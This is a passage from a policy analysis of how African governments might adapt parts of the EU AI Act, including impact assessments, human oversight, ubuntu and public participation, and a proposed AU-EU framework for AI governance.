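However, the legal benefit would be limited. Under the AI Act, companies can use reports from an EU country's sandbox as evidence of compliance, but a report from a Kenyan sandbox has no such status. Either the EU would have to recognise the Kenyan report or an EU country would have to admit the Kenyan company to its own sandbox, and Musoni and Mabika don't say which they mean. The two uses would also compete for the same few specialists. Testing a hiring tool for the Dutch market would teach Kenyan officials little about the digital lenders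 that have repeatedly broken Kenya's data protection law.

### The case against waiting

At the IGF panel, Malgieri made an argument that counts against Musoni's approach, although he was explaining Europe's choice, not responding to her. He said that a "wait-and-see" approach can lead legislators to act too late, when people may already have been harmed and society may depend so heavily on a company that it is "too big to sanction".

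Musoni called her position "wait-and-see" in 2023, but her proposal is more active than that. A regulator that enforces data protection law is already limiting what AI companies can do, and an AI law that nobody can enforce would not stop a country from becoming dependent on those companies. Her approach doesn't work for harms that existing law misses. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system might handle patients' data lawfully and still fail to detect their illness.

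The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u accept that Africa needs AI legislation but ask whether it needs another layer of digital laws while earlier ones remain largely unenforced. In a June 2026 article carried by allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) and Stuff, they agree with Musoni that African governments should not copy the EU. They criticise the Kenyan and Ethiopian AI bills for relying on European standards made for mature markets and well-funded regulators. Africa's first data protection laws also drew on European models with little regard for local conditions, which Yilma and Mutung'u suggest may be why enforcement is poor. Many countries have passed such a law without setting up or properly funding a regulator, which is a problem for Musoni's first step.

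Musoni can reply that this is why she puts enforcement first, and that one strong regulator costs less than two weak ones. The cases from Kenya, Senegal and Nigeria support her. But under her advice, the 17 countries with no working authority would spend years building one, with little protection in the meantime.

For that period, Yilma and Mutung'u suggest that governments seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as health care. Ethiopia and Rwanda have already used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer. A moratorium would block the faulty diagnostic system that data protection law misses, but it would also keep good screening tools out of places with few specialists. A health ministry could enforce it in public hospitals by not buying such systems. Musoni's sandbox would be a milder option. The ministry could allow a tool in a few clinics and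 compare its results with doctors' diagnoses, though it would need people able to judge those results.

Her sequence also lacks a test for when a country is ready to pass an AI law. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) warns that African policymakers will be "settling for less" than other regions if they stop at AI strategies. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, November 2026), a longer paper, puts less weight on sequence and calls for "simultaneous attention" to data infrastructure, institutions, regional coordination and ethical accountability. Governments could work on all four before passing an AI law, but they would still have to decide how much progress is enough.

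## What should African governments take from the EU, and what should they refuse?

Musoni wants African governments to borrow selectively from the AI Act. She recommends its protections for fundamental rights, its human oversight requirements and its impact assessments, but rejects an arrangement in which Europe writes the rules and Africa adopts them. She doesn't propose wording for the provisions she recommends, so a ministry that took her advice would still have to draft them.

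### Rights and human oversight

In her January 2024 note, Musoni singles out the Act's focus on human rights and its provision for "human oversight throughout the AI life cycle".

The AI Act protects the rights in the EU's own charter, so African governments would have to substitute African ones. In ECDPM's 2023 commentary, Musoni asks for laws in line with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which nearly every African state has ratified. The African Charter gives rights to whole peoples as well as individuals, including a right to development. But it has no explicit right to privacy, the right that face recognition most obviously threatens, so drafters would have to add one from the national constitution or data protection law.

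Musoni describes human oversight more broadly than the Act does. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it. If a system identifies people from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. The provider's duty to manage risks, by contrast, lasts for the system's whole life.

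The rule on over-trust is worth borrowing because it addresses the rubber-stamp approvals that most African data protection laws allow. The two-person rule would be harder to apply, since a small agency may not have two trained people to check each match.

### What an impact assessment involves

Musoni and Mabika want fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk systems such as "biometric identification tools". Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the organisation that uses the system must carry out the assessment before first use. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life or health insurance. A private employer in Rotterdam that buys a hiring tool from Nairobi doesn't have to do one, even though hiring is a high-risk use.

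Article 27 does not bind an African ministry that uses AI at home, so its government would have to write the assessment duty into national law. If it did, and the welfare ministry wanted software to help choose which households receive cash payments, the assessment would have six parts.

| What Article 27 asks for | What the ministry might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Ranking applicants by their survey answers and phone records |
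| How long and how often | Every three months for two years |
| Who is likely to be affected | All applicants, especially households without a phone |
| The specific risks to them | The software may wrongly reject poor families who have no phone records |
| Human oversight | A caseworker reviews each rejection and can reverse it |
| What happens if things go wrong | The ministry suspends the system, and applicants can complain to a named office |

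The ministry would then send the results to the authority that supervises AI systems and update the assessment if the facts changed. It could reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case. If it had already assessed the system under data protection law, it would only have to add what was missing.

Most of this is paperwork that a competent ministry could manage, but the fourth part depends on the company that built the software. The Act makes providers tell customers about their systems' known risks. A foreign vendor that doesn't sell in Europe has no such duty, so the ministry would have to demand the information in its purchase contract. The ministry would also need an authority to send the results to. In her 2024 note, Musoni suggests hiring AI experts to help data regulators carry out impact assessments. That would be more independent than the EU's system, in which the organisation that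 wants to use the AI does its own assessment, but it would give regulators more work.

Musoni and Mabika also expect too much of the assessment when they describe the Act as a model for limiting AI "to what is legally necessary". Article 27 doesn't require the ministry to show that the system is necessary, and the authority that receives the results doesn't have to approve them. The ministry could record that its software may reject poor families and then use it anyway. The limits come from other parts of the Act, such as its bans and its conditions on police use of live face recognition. Police normally need a completed assessment and prior approval from a judge or independent authority before using it. A government that copied only Article 27 would make agencies describe a system's risks but wouldn't limit its use.

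The Act's high-risk list is also a problem because the only biometric identification systems on it are "remote" ones, which identify people without their active involvement, usually from a distance. It leaves out systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so it would not cover most checks against a national identity card. In 2023, Musoni used Worldcoin's eye scans in Kenya as her example of exploitation. The list probably would not cover those either, because people stepped up to the device and agreed to the scan, and Worldcoin was a private company that provided no public service. An African law would need a wider list to cover them.

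Even so, the impact assessment may be one of the less burdensome parts of the Act to adopt. It applies mainly to public bodies, banks and insurers, so it mostly spares the start-ups that Kenya's Senate committee wanted to protect.

### Ubuntu and public participation

Musoni wants AI rules to reflect ubuntu, an African ethical idea often translated as "I am because we are". In 2024 she described it as valuing community over individuality. In 2026 she and Mabika noted that South Africa and the African Union had got ubuntu into the declaration of the 2025 G20 summit, and proposed adding it to a joint framework with the EU. They associate it with innovation that puts solving shared problems ahead of making profits.

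Musoni doesn't explain in any of her texts how ubuntu would change a rule. The closest she comes is a call for "citizen and community participation" in data governance and for fair sharing of benefits. In the welfare example, that could mean requiring the ministry to consult villages before using the software, or letting a village complain as a group. Article 27 already requires the ministry to identify the groups the software may affect, but not to talk to them. The Act's preamble only suggests that public bodies could do so.

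Ubuntu could also weaken protection. A government might argue that a national face database serves the community and that one person's objection should not block it. Musoni supports individual rights and ubuntu equally strongly, but she doesn't say which should prevail when they conflict. A drafter would have to settle that in the text, for example by letting communities add protections but never remove an individual's.

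The legal scholar Mehmet Unver argues in *Democratic AI governance* (2025) that the AI Act is no blueprint for Africa because it gives citizens too little say. The only individual rights he finds in it are the right to complain to the authority that supervises AI products and the right to ask for an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects the person asking. Both apply only once a system is in use or a rule has been broken. Companies and technical experts help write the standards and codes of conduct, but ordinary citizens have no comparable role.

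Article 85 of the EU AI Act opens the complaints procedure to "any natural or legal person", so Unver is too pessimistic when he calls it unclear whether people harmed by an AI system can complain. He is more convincing when he argues that officials will probably treat a complaint as a question of technical compliance. If they do, a complaint from a family that thinks software should play no part in welfare decisions would fail if the software met the standard.

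He wants the African Union to promote "civic spaces", where small groups of citizens discuss AI with trained moderators and send their collective view to regulators. These groups could comment on technical standards and on how authorities test and monitor AI systems. Their work would give ubuntu some of the practical content it lacks in Musoni's texts. But regulators could ignore the groups unless the law required a response, and a government that restricts public criticism is unlikely to host them in good faith.

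### What she would refuse

Musoni and Mabika reject a relationship between a "standards-setter" and a "standards-taker". In *The AI Scramble*, Gichana (2026) describes the same choice: developing countries can be "co-authors" of AI rules or "downstream implementers" of other people's. But governments that refuse to copy rules need people who can write better ones. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after readers found AI-generated references in it, according to iAfrica (2026).

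Musoni's second objection is to partners who use money to steer African rules. In 2023 she wrote that funders should avoid "imposing or influencing" African approaches to AI regulation. Funders can easily avoid imposing rules, but they can hardly help write a policy without influencing it. In her 2024 note, Musoni credits UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and a German development programme, among others, with a "crucial role" in supporting African countries' work on AI governance, and she invites the EU to continue. It would be more practical for governments to publish who paid for and drafted each text, and to keep the final decision for themselves.

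She also objects to a global agenda that leaves out African data, languages and values. In 2023 she pointed out that ChatGPT had too little data in African languages, and a year later she warned that imported systems could reinforce racial and gender bias. The AI Act could help with this if African countries adapted it. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to represent the people it will be used on, and to suit the place where they live. In a Ghanaian law, the same rule would require data about Ghanaians. But a law can't supply data that nobody has collected, so Musoni also wants investment in African datasets. The AI Act doesn't require foreign AI companies to work with small local businesses or invest in local innovation hubs, but in 2023 she advised African governments to make them do one or the other, using the size of their future markets as leverage.

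Others would refuse much more. Ayesha Bhatti calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a January 2026 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology. Bhatti leads the work on British and EU digital policy at the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF. The Free Market Foundation's *The ‘Brussels Effect’ and imperialism of expediency* makes a similar case from South Africa.

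Bhatti's best evidence is about data protection. Kenya copied the European rules in a bill that the EU supported and later praised as a model. Yet when she wrote, neither Kenya nor any other country in sub-Saharan Africa had the main commercial reward, an adequacy decision that would let personal data flow there freely from the EU.

Her economic evidence is weaker. She cites an earlier ITIF study that attributed a 9.1% loss of output in South Africa between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data. The GDPR only began to apply in 2018, so it can't explain that loss. Much of her other evidence comes from European companies, and some of her figures for what large technology firms contribute to poorer countries were published by Google and Meta. On the AI Act she mostly reasons by analogy with the GDPR, and her examples of countries copying it are Brazil, Peru and Turkey.

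Bhatti and Musoni agree that African countries should cooperate regionally and should not copy the Act wholesale. But Bhatti prefers flexible rules that hold companies accountable after something goes wrong, while Musoni favors impact assessments before a system is used. Musoni has the better argument for biometric systems, because people can't replace their irises if the scans leak.

### The joint framework

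Musoni and Mabika don't want Africa simply to turn away from Europe. They propose that the African Union and the EU write a joint framework for AI governance. It would combine the EU's experience of regulation with the AU's Continental AI Strategy and Data Policy Framework, and it would rest on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. They give it three principles:

1. Prevent "digital colonialism" by supporting African AI models, infrastructure and datasets.
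2. Strengthen accountability by building up data protection authorities or AI offices.
3. Carry out thorough risk assessments, including fundamental rights impact assessments.

Only the third principle describes a rule a legislature could pass. The first two depend mainly on money, and Musoni and Mabika don't say how much or who would pay it. They also don't say whether the framework would be a treaty or guidance.

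They think the seventh AU-EU summit, held in Luanda in November 2025, missed the chance to start this work. They call its declaration (Council of the European Union, *Joint Declaration*, 2025) weak and compare it unfavourably with the communiqué that the two sides' foreign ministers issued that May (African Union, *Joint communique*, 2025).

| | Ministers, May 2025 | Summit, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
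| AI | Should be "human-centric" and respect human rights | Should be "human-centric and trustworthy" and respect intellectual property |
| AI governance | Calls for AI strategies and digital governance frameworks | Nothing specific |
| Data | Support for a single African data market | Only a mention of data security in health |
| Work | A promise to manage the future of work together | No link between AI and jobs |
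| The AU's AI strategy and data framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Musoni and Mabika are right about the declaration, which mentions AI in one of its 49 paragraphs and does not address algorithmic bias or exploitative uses of data. They are also right that the ministers went further.

Musoni and Mabika overstate what the ministers agreed. They say the communiqué commits the two sides to aligning their AI governance frameworks, but the ministers called for strategies and frameworks without promising to make them compatible. Musoni and Mabika also criticise the summit declaration for leaving out the AU's own AI and data documents, but not the communiqué, which leaves them out too. Their proposal therefore has less political backing than they suggest.

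### Can the partners be equal?

The EU AI Act is already law, and only EU institutions can amend it. African governments could still negotiate over matters that remain open, such as technical standards, the recognition of African test results and the use of European money. Europeans and North Americans dominate the international committees that write AI standards, according to iAfrica.

European funding makes it harder for African governments to work with the EU as equals. *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in the Global South*, from France's public development bank, AFD, describes two projects run by the bank's subsidiary. One, in Senegal, helps carry out the national AI strategy and is paid for partly by the EU, France and Germany. The other, in Botswana, uses French AI expertise to modernise digital governance. Both may be useful, but a funder can easily shape the rules through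 this kind of support.

African governments have some bargaining power because Europe is competing with China and the United States for influence. A government with several possible partners can refuse terms it would otherwise have to accept. Bômont and Marangio (2026) report in *Africa's Digital Edge* that Ghana, Zambia and Zimbabwe turned down American health deals over concerns about data. They also acknowledge that the EU can't match the scale of Chinese finance.

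The Lawyers Hub, a digital law and policy organisation in Nairobi, has a more detailed plan than Musoni and Mabika's. It launched its report on Africa-Europe cooperation at a summit in the city in May 2026, according to TechTrends' *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa’s Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026). The report calls for a regular dialogue on AI between African and European data protection authorities, and for African participation in the EU's adequacy process. It also proposes an agreement on AI in elections before Africa's 2027 votes, an African-led research consortium and a $200 million fund for AI governance.

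Spread over five years and 54 countries, the fund would provide about $740,000 per country each year. That could pay for a small team of specialists, which many regulators lack. Whether it made the partnership more equal would depend on who controlled the spending. The plan is African, but the Lawyers Hub produced the report with support from AFD, a European funder.

The Lawyers Hub puts the initial cost of complying with the AI Act at €193,000 to €330,000 for a provider of a high-risk system, and at more than €400,000 with annual maintenance. The range matches a 2021 estimate for the European Commission of the cost of building a quality management system from scratch, so a company that already has one should pay less. For the Nairobi start-up with the hiring tool, compliance could still cost more than a first European contract is worth. If Kenya copied the provider duties, companies that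 never sell in Europe could face similar costs. That is a good reason for African governments to adopt the impact assessment before the rest of the high-risk chapter.

Cooperation in 2026 was mostly about investment. In March, Kenya became the first African country to open a Digital Dialogue with the EU, covering telecoms, AI innovation and digital public services. In May, officials from Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Tanzania met European companies to discuss business offers and AI infrastructure, according to the European Commission. A general implementation plan was due by late May, six months after the Luanda declaration. In September, Bômont and Marangio, who work for the EU's security studies institute, were still urging the EU to make its digital rules compatible with Africa's and to build on African-led frameworks. They describe no joint AU-EU rules on AI.
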